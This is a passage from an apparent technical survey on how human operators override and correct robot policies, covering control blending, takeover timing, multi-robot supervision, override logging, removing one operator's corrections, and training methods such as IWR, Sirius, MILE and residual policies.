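Suppose the docking robot's policy outputs a left turn of 10 degrees a second, and the operator steers right at 20. Counting right as positive, an α of 0.5 gives 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 20 = 5. The robot turns right at 5 degrees a second, a quarter of the rate the operator wanted. To get the full 20, the operator would have to steer at 50, which the joystick may not allow.

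Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *SAPS*, which compared ways of sharing control of a robot arm. Fourteen people used a gamepad to help a vision-language-action model with tasks that it rarely completed alone. One method replaced the model's action with the person's, one averaged the two, and one set α by how closely the two commands agreed. α is close to 0 when the commands point the same way, 0.5 when they are at right angles, and close to 1 when they are opposed.

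| Who controls the arm | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Operator alone | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Full replacement during overrides | 65.5% | 77.4% |
| Equal average during overrides | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| Share set by agreement | 75.0% | 67.2% |

In simulation, the equal average was no better than the operator alone. Zhou and colleagues think this is probably because one task required a long movement opposite to the model's. On the real arm, full replacement ranked first, but roughly 80 runs per method are too few to be sure of that ranking.

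They didn't retrain the model, so their results don't show which kind of override teaches more. Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BlenDAgger* by training policies on the blended actions. In their system, the agent keeps more control when the operator steers in a similar direction to the agent, when the camera images resemble the training data and when the operator pushes gently. For example, if the directions match perfectly and the policy's confidence is 0.9 out of 1, a push at 20% of full strength leaves the agent with about 84% of the control. A push at 50% leaves it with 13%, so an operator can take full control by pushing harder. The system calculates separate shares for horizontal movement, height and rotation.

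After five rounds, the policies trained on blended actions beat those trained on full overrides by at least 30 percentage points on both real tasks, stowing a can in a cupboard and scooping almonds. They also did better on two of three simulated tasks. However, the operators were two of the researchers. With data from 14 novices, blending gave better results in three of four comparisons, and the gains over the starting policies were smaller. The novices collected data faster with blending, but Smith and colleagues found no difference in how the novices rated the experience.

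Blending made the changes of control 57% smoother, which may explain the advantage. It also kept the corrections 14% closer to the earlier training data. That may make them easier to learn from, but it also means the robot encounters fewer of the unfamiliar situations that make overrides useful.

Averaging two safe paths can also produce an unsafe one, as *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) points out. If the docking robot's policy steers left around a table leg and the operator steers right, the average goes straight into the leg. Some actions, such as opening or closing a gripper, can't be averaged. Zhou and colleagues let the operator switch the gripper directly, and on the real arm the model could not reverse the operator's choice for five seconds.

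### The moment of the switch

A full override can begin with a jolt. Suppose the system treats the position of the operator's hand as the target for the gripper, and that target is 10 centimetres to the left of the gripper when the operator takes over. At 20 steps a second, the gripper would have to move at 2 metres a second to reach the target in one step.

Tang and Zhi give the operator a second pair of arms to hold. The policy moves both pairs together while it is in control, so the pair the operator holds is already in the right position at takeover. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a handheld controller instead. When the operator presses the trigger, the system matches the hand's current position to the gripper's, and from then on it passes on only the hand's movements.

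In *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (Ingelhag, Munkeby and colleagues, 2025), the operator presses a trigger to immediately override a running diffusion policy and releases it to hand control back. The system transmits the speed of the operator's hand instead of its position. This prevents a jump in position, but a robot in full motion can still stop abruptly if the operator's hand isn't moving. Smith and colleagues soften such changes by raising the operator's share of control over several steps, for example to a half, then three-quarters, then seven-eighths.

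Ingelhag and colleagues tested their switch on a robot that scoops rice from one bowl to another. Over ten trials, a policy trained on 20 demonstrations and 40 takeovers moved an average of 49.2 grams in 45 seconds. One trained on 60 demonstrations moved 41.0 grams, although its training data was almost twice as long.

When a policy plans several actions at once, a takeover can interrupt a plan. If the robot resumed the old plan afterwards, it might head back towards the mistake. In Jiang and colleagues' system, PHIL, the policy plans 1.5 seconds ahead and replaces its plan with a new one every half second. It keeps planning from current camera images during the override, but the robot doesn't execute those plans. When the operator releases the trigger, the robot follows the latest plan, which is at most half a second old.

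PHIL also shows these plans to the operator through a headset that draws the gripper's next 1.5 seconds of movement as coloured trails in the real workspace. The operator can step in before the robot makes a mistake and see when the policy is ready to take over again. On four real tasks, policies trained this way succeeded 70.3% of the time, compared with 44.0% for HG-DAgger without the preview. With a vision-language-action model on three of the tasks, the success rates were 76.9% and 57.8%.

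The preview doesn't account for all of PHIL's improvement, because PHIL also uses a different training method, which teaches the policy to prefer the operator's actions to its own rejected plans. When Jiang and colleagues trained policies on early and late corrections with ordinary imitation, the early ones gave success rates of 56%, 40%, 28% and 36% on the four tasks, and the late ones gave 56%, 48%, 24% and 20%. With PHIL's training method, early corrections gave higher success rates than late ones on every task.

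Early corrections, like demonstrations, rarely show a recovery, but policies trained on late corrections more often made recovery movements when nothing had gone wrong. With ordinary imitation, a mixture of early and late corrections did better than either alone on all four tasks. PHIL's training method did much worse with the mixture, so the best time for the operator to step in depends on how the developers will use the data.

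Network delay makes timing harder. If the docking robot moves at 20 centimetres a second, and the video and the operator's command together take a quarter of a second to travel, the robot moves another 5 centimetres before the correction arrives. The operator may then steer too hard, see the result late and steer too hard the other way. Kelly and colleagues compare this kind of overcorrection to the oscillations that pilots can cause when they try to steady an aircraft.

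The recent experiments provide little evidence about delays of this size. Zhou and colleagues measured a delay of only about 15 milliseconds between the controller and the real arm. A preview of 1.5 seconds could in principle compensate for a much longer delay, but PHIL's operator was in the same workspace as the robot.

The rule for returning control to the agent usually needs to be stricter than the rule for giving it to the operator, because with a single threshold, control would switch back and forth whenever the score hovered around it. ThriftyDAgger calls the operator when risk is among the highest 1% of earlier values, but returns control only when risk is below the median and the policy's proposed action is close to the operator's. AutoIntervene returns control when the policy's plan passes both tests twice in a row, with the thresholds now at 30% instead of 5%. It also searches its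 whole memory then, because the operator may have completed a stage of the task.

Tang and Zhi argue that people tend to keep control too long, which fills the record with examples of things the policy could already do. Their human-gated overrides took almost 50% more time than the automatic ones, but the two methods also started overrides at different times, which could explain part of the difference.

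### One operator, many agents

The docking robot needs 4 seconds of steering in every other one-minute run, or a thirtieth of the operator's time, so one person could in principle look after 30 such robots. If the operator also needs 10 seconds to look at a new screen and understand the problem, each request takes 14 seconds and the limit falls to eight robots. Even with eight, requests will sometimes coincide. If three robots call at once, the third waits 28 seconds, almost half a run. That delay is often acceptable for a program filling in a web form, but not for a car in the middle of a junction.

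In the ThriftyDAgger study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots for 350 steps. With the automatic gates, they played a memory card game whenever no robot needed help. The robots completed 9.2 tasks on average with ThriftyDAgger, but 5.1 when the participants had to watch all three and decide when to intervene. Robots waited 25.8 steps on average with ThriftyDAgger, compared with 37 to 38 under two older automatic gates. Participants also found 33 pairs of cards, compared with 21 under the better of those two, so fewer interruptions helped them with their other work.

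With more robots, the system also has to rank the requests. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gave each robot a priority score and sent any free operator to the highest-scoring robot that didn't already have one. Its best ranking put robots that had already failed and could not continue first, then those in unfamiliar situations, then those at risk of failing. Operators had to stay with a robot for a minimum time, to prevent constant switching. Early in training, when the policy was still bad, failed robots had to wait because restarting them produced no useful training data, while steering other robots did.

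To compare rankings, they used the *return on human effort*:

(operators ÷ robots) × total reward ÷ (1 + total operator time).

Halving the operators' time for the same number of completed tasks roughly doubles this score. In simulations with 100 robots and 10 operators, their ranking scored up to 8.8 times as high as the alternatives. It also nearly eliminated waiting after the initial period, but in a task where a robot hand had to turn a cube, rescuing failed robots quickly mostly gave them more chances to drop the cube again.

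The simulated operators were trained programs that could switch robots instantly and always understood the situation. In a physical test with four robot arms and two people, the advantage was small. Hoque and colleagues suggest that one reason is that people choose arbitrarily between equally good actions, which can make a policy that imitates them appear uncertain when it doesn't need help. The remote operator in that test worked over the internet but used a keyboard to choose one push at a time, so delay mattered much less than it would in continuous steering.

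A system can also make better use of an operator's time by learning which robots that person would choose to help. Hoque and colleagues describe an earlier system by Swamy and colleagues that observed an operator supervising four robots, then used what it learned to direct the same person's attention among twelve.

Automated helpers like those in UniIntervene++ could reduce requests much further. If a human is needed for only 0.77% of steps, one person could in theory support about 130 arms. But Lin and colleagues tested a single arm, and most of the human takeovers came early in training. If 130 arms started learning on the same day, many would need help at once.

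## Recording an override and its results

A training program needs the action at every step, including actions that the agent proposed but the robot never carried out. A video of the operator straightening the docking robot would show a person what happened, but it would not be enough for training.

### What to store at each step

Suppose that in one 600-step run of the hypothetical docking robot, the operator takes over after 50 seconds and hands control back 4 seconds later. These are seven of the steps, with turns in degrees a second:

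| Time | Distance from centre line | Proposed turn | Executed turn | In control | Reward | Part of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30.0 s | 1 cm left | 1 right | 1 right | Agent | −1 | Ordinary |
| 48.5 s | 4 cm left | 3 left | 3 left | Agent | −1 | Before |
| 49.9 s | 10 cm left | 6 left | 6 left | Agent | −1 | Before |
| 50.0 s | 10 cm left | 6 left | 20 right | Operator | −1 | Override |
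| 53.9 s | 1 cm left | 2 right | 3 right | Operator | −1 | Override |
| 54.0 s | 1 cm left | 2 right | 2 right | Agent | −1 | After |
| 59.9 s | 0 cm | 0 | 0 | Agent | 0 | After |

The distance stands in for the real observation, which would be a camera image and the wheel speeds. Each step's next observation is on the following line of the full log, so only the last step needs an extra image, to show that the robot docked. The policy version, the operator's identity and the outcome apply to the whole run, so the system can store them once per run.

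The columns for the executed action and the policy's proposed action differ only during an override. In *I3L*, Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026) record both at every step for robots with arms, a torso and wheels. The executed action produced the next observation. During an override, the proposed action is the one the operator rejected, and some training methods use it as an example of what not to do. Running a saved diffusion policy again on the saved image might not reproduce the proposed action, because the policy starts from random noise each time.

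Some proposals made during an override are acceptable. In the system that shows the operator the policy's plans, Jiang and colleagues do not treat a plan as rejected if it is on display when the operator releases the trigger, because releasing it means that the plan looks acceptable. The policy plans only every half second, so a very short override can fall between two plans and produce no rejected plans.

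The executed action can also differ from what the person or program in control commanded. *LogLook* (2026) describes a robot whose log has a line for every action, including the gripper's opening and height measured immediately afterwards. If the motion planner rejects a command, the line reads "NOT EXECUTED". The docking robot would need a similar entry if a safety rule stopped its wheels while the operator was pushing the joystick forward.

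The survey *Physical AI* recommends also recording what triggered the override and its purpose, because the agent should learn different things from an operator who pulls back to protect something than from one who is recovering the task. If the operator reverses because a dog is lying beside the charger, a policy trained on the unlabelled record might learn to back away from chargers.

Finally, the policy version identifies which policy made each mistake. *RoboLineage* (2026), a record-keeping system for robot laboratories, freezes the list of runs before each round of training and links it to the resulting policy, the policy's predecessor and the version of the training code. When a new policy starts missing the charger, a developer can look up which runs it learned from.

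### The four parts of a run

The column showing who was in control is enough to divide the run into four parts. In the example, these are 485 ordinary steps, 15 steps just before the override, 40 during it and 60 after it.

The ordinary steps are only weak evidence that the agent was doing well. The override is evidence of a better action, at least in the operator's opinion, and the steps before it suggest that something was going wrong. In *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) labeled the steps before an override separately so that training could ignore them. When they treated those steps as ordinary ones instead, the retrained policies did worse on both simulated tasks, although only one person operated the robot in each task.

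But it is often unclear which of those steps was the mistake. *Q-OIL* found that people tend to step in when progress stalls. A stalled robot may not be doing anything obviously wrong at any single step.

The steps after the override show whether the policy can finish from a position the operator corrected, but not whether it could have reached that position alone. *Physical AI* therefore counts the whole run as assisted even if the agent completes the task. If the operator has to take over again a second later, control probably returned to the policy too early. Neither Ai and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues label these steps separately, but a developer can identify them by their place in the run.

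### How far back the mistake lies

Liu and colleagues set the "before" window at 15 steps because their operator took about 2 seconds to react. Ai and colleagues also used 15 steps, but their robots took 30 steps a second, so the window lasted only half a second. A developer who copies a window from another system should therefore copy its length in seconds rather than its number of steps.

If the window before an override is too short, it misses the mistake, which then counts as ordinary behaviour, and if it is too long, good actions count as bad ones. No fixed length suits every override. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) quotes a participant who waited 10 to 20 seconds when a robot got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself. After a wait that long, a 2-second window would cover only time the robot spent at the wall, and the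 turn that took it there would count as ordinary behaviour.

Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, tested window lengths in simulated driving with human operators. They started from an earlier method that marks the steps before an override as bad, and tried windows of 5 and 30 steps. Marking all 30 steps as bad worked poorly, probably because many of them were fine. They ended up using the 30-step window only to decide which steps outside it to mark as good. Even then, every highway test run ended in a crash or off the proper road.

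Their own method asks the operator to rate each delay from 1, for a minor mistake, to 4, for an override too late to prevent a crash. It then learns which actions tend to lead to overrides by comparing stretches of driving with and without them. With these ratings, 34% of highway runs ended badly, compared with 58% when they replaced the ratings with the delay they had asked the operator to aim for. A column for the rating is therefore worth having, and operators can fill it in after the session.

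A better window can't make up for everything a late override leaves out. If the operator takes the wheel just before the car hits a tree, the record shows how to avoid the tree but not how to stay on the road. Zhu and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid on equally large sets of corrections from a programmed expert. The average reward was 4,165 when the expert stepped in early and 3,343 when it stepped in late.

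Another approach is to leave the doubtful steps out. Sa, Stulov and Bhageria (2026), in *ValueFormer*, trained a network to detect mistakes by a sandwich-making robot. They labelled the behaviour as bad from 1.5 seconds before each takeover, and excluded the steps between 5 and 1.5 seconds before it from training. With hand-made labels alone, the network flagged 35% of mistakes before the operator reacted. Adding the takeover labels raised this to 95%, with the same rate of false alarms. The exact limits don't seem critical, because using 2 and 6 seconds instead also beat the hand-made labels alone. However, the test counted a moment as a mistake if an operator had stepped in, so the network may have learned the operators' habits as well as the robot's errors.

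*Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) instead penalizes the steps leading up to an override, with smaller penalties for earlier steps. The robot takes 7 steps a second. The last step before an override loses 0.05 of its reward, the one before that 0.03, and the one before that 0.018. These penalties are tiny compared with the reward of 10 for success. On a simple peg-insertion task, the robot reached 100% success after 8 minutes of training with the penalties, compared with 92% after 30 minutes without them.

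### What to keep, and where

Autonomous steps and failures are worth saving along with the overrides, which contain the corrections. The autonomous steps show how often the agent needed help, and the failures show what it should avoid. Zhu and colleagues added runs that nobody had supervised, including the crashes, and the share of highway runs that ended badly fell from 50% to the 34% given above.

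The log of a failed run is more useful if it shows where the failure began. Sa and colleagues point out that if every step of a failed run gets a value of zero, the network learns to predict failure even from a good start. They had a person mark which of the six ingredients the robot had failed on, and lowered the value only from that point on.

The policy should not necessarily imitate every step kept in the log. Ai and colleagues compared imitating everything in the log with imitating only the demonstrations and overrides. In a simulated task of moving strawberries into a bowl, the policy succeeded 53.2% of the time before the corrections. After four rounds, its success rate rose to 92.8% when it imitated only the demonstrations and overrides, but fell to 10.8% when it imitated everything. On a second task, which involved opening a fridge and picking up a radio, the two methods were almost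 equal, at 90.0% and 88.0%.

Runs that experts have rejected can also end up in the training set by accident. *RoboLineage* keeps these runs for analysis but separates them from the training data. In a test, experts had rejected 194 of 500 runs. Its automatic review let through about 4 of those 194, while an AI model that simply judged the videos let through about 31.

A system with limited storage must discard some runs. Liu and colleagues limited the memory to 500 runs and compared five ways of choosing which to discard. Discarding the runs with the fewest overrides did at least as well as keeping everything, even on a task with more than 3,000 runs, and training took half as long. The other four rules did worse than keeping everything. But the human and the robot together completed the task in every run, so the experiment doesn't show whether failed runs are safe to discard.

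Many systems keep the operator's steps in a separate buffer, because these steps are rare and random sampling would mostly miss them. Iavorskaia and colleagues store every step of online training, including the overrides, in one buffer. A second buffer holds the original demonstrations and a copy of the overrides. Each training batch has 64 steps, half from each buffer.

For the docking robot, this might help less than it seems. If the log holds 29,000 autonomous steps, 1,000 override steps and 20 demonstrations of 600 steps each, a batch of 64 from a single buffer would contain 1.5 override steps on average. With two buffers it would contain only 3.5, because the demonstrations take up most of the second one. If the overrides had their own buffer, supplying half of each batch, each batch would contain at least 32 override steps. The buffers needn't be separate files, since the training program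 can do the same thing using a label on each step.

### Recording faults

The worst recording mistake is probably to log the proposed action as the executed one. In the docking table, the step at 50.0 seconds would then show a left turn, followed by images of the robot turning right. A policy trained to imitate the overrides would learn the action that the operator had rejected, and reinforcement learning would wrongly attribute the recovery to the left turn.

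Timing errors are a less obvious problem. In Ai and colleagues' system, the robot's main loop runs at 30 Hz, the operator's handheld controller at 100 Hz and the touch sensor that detects a takeover at 200 Hz, so the recorder has to align their outputs. Suppose the docking robot's recorder receives each image 0.3 seconds later than the policy does, and timestamps it on arrival. At 20 centimetres a second, each image is then paired with an action that the robot took 6 centimetres further on. If the signal showing who is in control is also 0.3 seconds late, the recorder attributes the operator's first three steps in each override to the agent, and the agent's first three steps afterwards to the operator. *RoboLineage* checks before training that timestamps line up, but doesn't measure how much damage misaligned ones do.

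The start and end of an override are hard to record correctly even when the clocks agree. On one of Ai and colleagues' robots, the operator stays in control for half a second after letting go, so that a brief loss of contact doesn't return control to the policy. That adds about 15 steps in which nobody is holding the controller. On another robot, the command shifts gradually from the policy's to the operator's over the first 2 seconds. If a log stored only the operator's input, it wouldn't match the actual command for most of those 60 steps. After some overrides, the arm also holds still until it gets a new plan, and Ai and colleagues don't count this pause as an action the policy proposed.

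### Removing one person's corrections

An operator may later withdraw consent, or turn out to have taught the robot something harmful. In *Who Taught the Robot That?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) studied whether developers can then undo that operator's teaching. They simulated a robot that carries an object through one of two gaps in a wall, and an arm that places objects on a shelf. Three programmed users with different preferences took turns correcting each robot. After every session of 10 runs, the policy received 200 training updates.

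The log has one record per session. Each record contains the user, the time, the corrections and the robot's own action at each correction. It also contains the number of training updates, the random seed and a copy of the policy from before the session. The seed determines which examples the training program draws and in what order, so repeating all the logged updates from the starting policy reproduces the final policy exactly.

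To remove a user, Pathak and Krishna went back to the policy from just before that user's first session and repeated every later session except that user's. They compared the result with the policy the robot would have had if the user had never taken part. They could calculate that second policy only because the users were programs, which could repeat the whole experiment with one user left out.

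Training involves chance, so even two runs that vary only in their random seeds end up different. When users took full control, the difference that remained after replaying the log was 0.91 times the difference between two such runs in the delivery task and 0.90 times in the arm task, which is as close as anyone could expect.

Deleting the person's data and retraining on everything else at once did worse, at 1.30 times the noise in the delivery task. The main problem was the order of training, because the latest sessions have the most effect on the final policy. Replaying the same sessions in a random order also made the result worse. The removed person's influence on other users' corrections did not explain the delivery result, because the figure was also 1.30 when every user corrected the original policy, so that nobody's corrections depended on anyone else's. In the arm task, though, independent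 corrections reduced the error by about a quarter.

Partial overrides were much harder to undo, because the recorded action includes part of the agent's own action. For example, suppose an earlier user has taught the docking robot to turn left at 10 degrees a second, and a second operator steers right at 20 with a 30% share of control. The executed action is 0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × 20 = −1, a slight left turn. If the policy had proposed going straight, the same input would have produced a right turn of 6. Deleting the first user's records leaves that difference of 7 degrees a second in the second user's records.

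With a 30% share, replay left a difference of 1.50 times the noise in the delivery task and 1.69 times in the arm task. Pathak and Krishna tried to rebuild each correction by adding the logged nudge to the replayed policy's action, but this did worse than plain replay. Even rebuilding corrections from the users' true preferences, which a real developer wouldn't know, hardly brought the robot's actions closer to the target. The removed user had also changed which situations the other users saw, and no log contains the corrections those users would have given in other situations.

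A developer could instead keep training with the remaining users and hope the unwanted habit fades. In the delivery task, one harmful user had raised the share of trips through a particular gap by 66 percentage points. After eight more rounds with users who all preferred the other gap, 10 points of that increase remained, because the harmful user's corrections were still in the replay buffer. Deleting them left 1 point.

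The log was less useful for working out who had taught the robot what. With six users, replaying the log without each user in turn ranked their influence no better than counting their corrections. With three users, one of them clearly harmful, the same method identified the harmful user in 85–95% of trials. The effects were small throughout. Even a policy that still contained a user's teaching differed from the one without it by only 1.0 to 1.75 times the noise, and real people would correct less consistently than these simulated users. The log also contains the removed person's data, so full removal means deleting those records and the later copies of the policy after the replay.

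## Training the agent to imitate the corrections

The simplest way to use a log of overrides is to add the operator's steps to the training data and repeat the behaviour cloning that produced the first policy. For each recorded observation *s*, the policy outputs an action π(*s*), and the training program adjusts the network to reduce the average of

‖π(*s*) − *a*‖²,

which is the squared difference between that output and the recorded action *a*. The formula makes no distinction between a correction and any other step, so a kind of step that is rare in the log has little effect on the policy.

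### Why rare corrections have little effect

In the 50 docking runs, 1,000 of the 30,000 steps were overrides, or 3.3%. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the network cannot tell a crooked approach from ordinary driving, and that the operator always turned right at 20 degrees a second while the policy drove straight the rest of the time. The network would then minimize its squared error by outputting the average of the recorded actions, about 0.7 degrees a second, and the robot would barely turn. If the training program draws half of each batch from the overrides, the average rises to 10 degrees a second. Each override step is then 29 times as likely to be drawn as each autonomous step, because 1,000 steps fill one half of the batch and 29,000 fill the other.

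A real network can partly distinguish the two situations, so the effect is usually milder. Mandlekar and colleagues measured it on their rod-threading task, where a policy trained on a uniform mixture of all the data succeeded 74.7% of the time and one trained on balanced batches 87.3%. But each method had collected its own corrections, so the balanced policy may also have had better data. When they trained both ways on the same data, the success rate was still higher with balancing, by 10 percentage points on one dataset, 7 on another and 1 on the third. The 1-point difference is too small to be meaningful with three training runs per figure.

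### Giving corrections more weight

Mandlekar and colleagues call the balanced method *Intervention Weighted Regression*, or IWR. Its loss is

(average of ‖π(*s*) − *a*‖² over override steps) + (average of ‖π(*s*) − *a*‖² over all other steps).

This amounts to multiplying the error on each override step by α, the number of other steps divided by the number of override steps. For the 50 docking runs, α is 29.

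They justify the method by describing training as a problem that the operator and the training program take turns to solve. The operator improves the data, and the program fits the policy to it. In their account, the operator chooses the distribution of recorded runs, *q*, that maximises

(average of log *R* over *q*) − KL(*q* ‖ *p*),

where *R* is a run's total reward, *p* is the distribution of runs that the current policy would produce alone, and KL measures how far *q* departs from *p*. Nobody calculates this quantity. It does give a reason to keep the autonomous steps, since they hold the data close to what the policy already does. It doesn't determine α, and the researchers settled on equal halves because that worked on all their datasets.

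In IWR, the start of an override is evidence that the robot has reached a bottleneck, a place where only a precise series of actions will succeed. The override shows a way through. The absence of an override is much weaker evidence that the robot is acting well. The policy continues to copy its own unsupervised actions mainly so that it doesn't change too much between rounds. A policy trained without those actions may start making different mistakes in different places, where the existing corrections don't help.

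One operator also collected all the corrections in a single large round. The threading policy did about as well as it had after three rounds, but on the longer coffee task the success rate was about 7% lower.

Liu and colleagues refined the weighting in a system called Sirius, on the reasoning that an operator who steps in has stopped trusting the robot. Sirius sorts the steps into four classes and minimises

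−(average of *w* × log π(*a* | *s*)), with *w* = *P*\*(*c*) / *P*(*c*).

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability the policy gives the recorded action, *P*(*c*) is the share of the log in class *c*, and *P*\*(*c*) is the share the developer wants that class to have. Liu and colleagues set *P*\* to one half for overrides and zero for the steps just before them. Demonstrations keep their true share, and ordinary autonomous steps get the rest.

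Suppose the docking log also contains 20 demonstrations of 600 steps each, and that the 15 steps before each override count as suspect. The two methods then give these weights:

| Kind of step | Steps | Share of log | Weight in IWR | Weight in Sirius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override | 1,000 | 2.4% | 21 | 21 |
| Just before an override | 375 | 0.9% | 0.51 | 0 |
| Other autonomous | 28,625 | 68.2% | 0.51 | 0.31 |
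| Demonstration | 12,000 | 28.6% | 0.51 | 1 |

The methods treat overrides the same way, but Sirius ignores the suspect steps and gives a demonstration about three times the weight of an autonomous step. The extra weight matters most in early rounds, when the robot's own behaviour is still poor.

Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated tasks, fitting a nut onto a column and hanging a tool on a hook, and two tasks on a real arm, inserting gears and packing a coffee pod. After three rounds, Sirius had the highest success rate on all four. They report that it beat the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on the real arm. The real-arm figure is much less certain than a gain that large would usually be, because it comes from one training run per method and 32 trials. The operator's share of the work also fell with each round, and it fell faster than with IWR.

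They also varied the share given to overrides. Performance on both simulated tasks was best at one half and fell at higher and lower shares. They attribute the drop at higher shares to too little variety in the training data. The docking robot's 1,000 override steps come from only 25 corrections, and a higher weight makes the policy fit those 25 more closely without adding new ones.

The one-half rule has carried over to much larger policies. In *DexHiL*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the Sirius formula to train a vision-language-action model that controls an arm and a many-jointed hand on two tasks, pulling a tissue from a box and picking up a soft toy. After three rounds, success rates were 20% higher on one task and 30% higher on the other than with the same amount of demonstration data. Han and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the weighting.

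### Learning from the decision to step in

IWR and Sirius both copy the robot's action wherever nobody intervened. But an operator who leaves the robot alone may not think its action was the best one, only that it wasn't bad enough to be worth correcting. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, built a model of this decision. The operator compares the action they would take with what they expect the robot to do, and steps in if the improvement is worth the effort. If the operator's own choice would be *a*, the probability of an override is

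Φ( ln π_h(*a* | *s*) − average of ln π_h(*a*′ | *s*) − *c* ).

π_h is the probability that the operator would choose a given action, and *a*′ is an action that the operator expects from the robot. The constant *c* is the effort of stepping in. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The logarithms stand in for the values of the actions, because the model assumes that people choose better actions more often.

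Suppose the docking robot can only turn left or right, and the operator would choose right 90% of the time from its present position. This time, the operator would turn right but expects the robot to turn left. The difference is ln 0.9 − ln 0.1, or 2.2, so with *c* = 1 the probability of an override is Φ(1.2), or 88%. If the operator expects the robot to turn right as well, the difference is zero and the probability falls to Φ(−1), or 16%. With a clumsy interface and *c* = 3, the operator would override even the wrong turn only about 21% of the time, so their inaction would provide little information.

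The training program doesn't know π_h or what the operator expects, so it trains a network for each. The first network is also the robot's new policy. The loss has two equally weighted parts:

- *J*₁ = −average of [ν ln *p* + (1 − ν) ln(1 − *p*)] over all steps, where *p* is the predicted probability of an override and ν is 1 if one happened and 0 if not.
- *J*₂ = −average of ln π(*a* | *s*) over the override steps, where *a* is the operator's action.

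*J*₂ is ordinary imitation, while *J*₁ uses the steps on which the operator did not intervene. If the operator apparently expected the agent to turn left and did not override it, *J*₁ favours a policy that rates a left turn nearly as highly as its preferred action. After training, the developers discard the network that models the operator's expectations.

In simulation, Korkmaz and Bıyık compared MILE with IWR, Sirius, HG-DAgger and other methods on a lunar-landing game and three robot-arm tasks, using at most 15 runs with overrides. MILE was best or tied for best on all four. However, the simulated operators decided when to step in using the same formula that MILE assumes, an advantage it wouldn't have with people. The other methods also lacked the demonstrations they normally use. On the one task where the researchers provided a few, IWR, Sirius and HG-DAgger became competitive.

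The real-robot results are therefore more informative. A person corrected an arm that had to push an eight-sided block through a matching hole, which its initial policy couldn't do. MILE reached 80% success after four rounds of three runs each, while the imitation methods it was compared with hardly improved. In a separate study with ten participants, the model was better than an ordinary classifier at predicting when people would step in.

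The model has obvious gaps. It predicts each decision from the robot's current state, but people often wait to see whether the robot will recover. It also assumes that operators know what the robot is about to do. Finally, someone has to choose *c*, and Korkmaz and Bıyık used values from 3 to 150 depending on the task.

### Going back before going on

Developers can also change what the operator demonstrates. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) kept the ordinary imitation loss and gave operators two rules. After taking over, they must bring the robot back to a familiar position before completing the current part of the task, and the run must end when the override ends.

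If a docking robot stopped crookedly against the edge of its charger, most operators would probably wriggle it into place from there. Under the first rule, the operator instead reverses half a metre, lines the robot up and drives in. Reversing is easy to learn because the robot can stop in many acceptable places, whereas there is only one way to dock. It also returns the robot to an area where it already has plenty of training data. However, a method that judged each action by how close it brought the robot to the charger would count reversing as a mistake.

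A robot that can back off after a failed docking attempt can try again. If each attempt succeeds 60% of the time and the robot always recovers from a failure, its chance of docking within three attempts is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. If it recovers only 90% of the time, the chance is about 89%. Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent, but a robot that misjudges the charger's position may miss in the same way each time.

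Operators rarely provide such recoveries unprompted. Hu and colleagues classified the steps in ordinary overrides on a simulated assembly task and found one recovery step for every three correction steps, falling to one for every ten in later rounds. Their first rule kept the ratio between 1:1 and 1:2. In a sample from DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations, only 3.68% of runs contained any recovery.

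After training on 5 hours of data, a two-armed robot put a shirt on a hanger and hung it up in 78.3% of 60 trials. An earlier system had needed about 89 hours of demonstrations to reach 75.0%. This comparison is loose because the two laboratories used different robots and policies, and their tasks were similar but not identical. Hu and colleagues made a more reliable comparison on their own robot, where their method needed at most half as much data as training on full demonstrations. The method also beat HG-DAgger on all three of their real tasks.

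The second rule exists because an operator's help puts the robot in positions it might not have reached alone, so data from the rest of the run may be of little use to it. In simulation, ending the run after each override worked better than letting it continue. Han and colleagues do nearly the opposite, keeping the part of each run from the last override to the end of the task. Neither group compared the two rules on the other's robot.

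Hu and colleagues also found that policies that made more recoveries succeeded more often. But they compared policies from successive training rounds, and the later ones had more data of every kind, so recovery may not explain the whole improvement.

### Adding a correction to a fixed policy

All the methods so far retrain the main policy, which can be expensive and can damage skills it already has. A *residual policy* avoids this. The main policy, or *base*, stays as it is, and a small second network learns what to add to its output:

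executed action = base action + residual.

If the docking robot's base policy proposes turning left at 6 degrees a second and the operator turns right at 20, the residual to learn is 26 degrees a second to the right. When the operator does nothing, the target is usually zero.

*Compliant Residual DAgger* (Xu, Hou et al., 2025) tested this on two tasks that depend on touch: standing up books that lie flat on a shelf, and stretching a belt over two pulleys. The operator nudged the robot by hand rather than remotely, pushing on a handle attached to the arm while the base policy kept running. The base policy had learned from 150 demonstrations. A residual policy trained on 50 corrected runs raised success from 40% to 100% on the books and from 20% to 70% on the belt, in 20 trials each.

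Retraining the base on the old and new data together changed its success rate by −2 percentage points on the books and +5 on the belt, averaged over three ways of collecting corrections. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of corrections relative to the original data. Training the base further on the corrections alone lowered its success rate by 30 points on the books and 15 on the belt. But the residual policy also received readings from a force sensor, which the base could not use. Without force readings, the best method reached only 55% on the books and 50% on the belt, so a good part of the gain came from the sensor.

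They also varied which steps the training program drew most often, and the short period just after a correction began worked best. Adding the steps just before the correction lowered success, which agrees with Liu and colleagues' decision to give those steps no weight.

The operator of a residual system needn't wait for a training round. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, updated the residual after each run in which the operator took over, while the operator carried on working. They argue that one design choice had prevented earlier attempts from succeeding, which is giving the residual network the base action as an input. Let *b* be the base action, *h* the operator's action and Δ the residual. The error in the residual is

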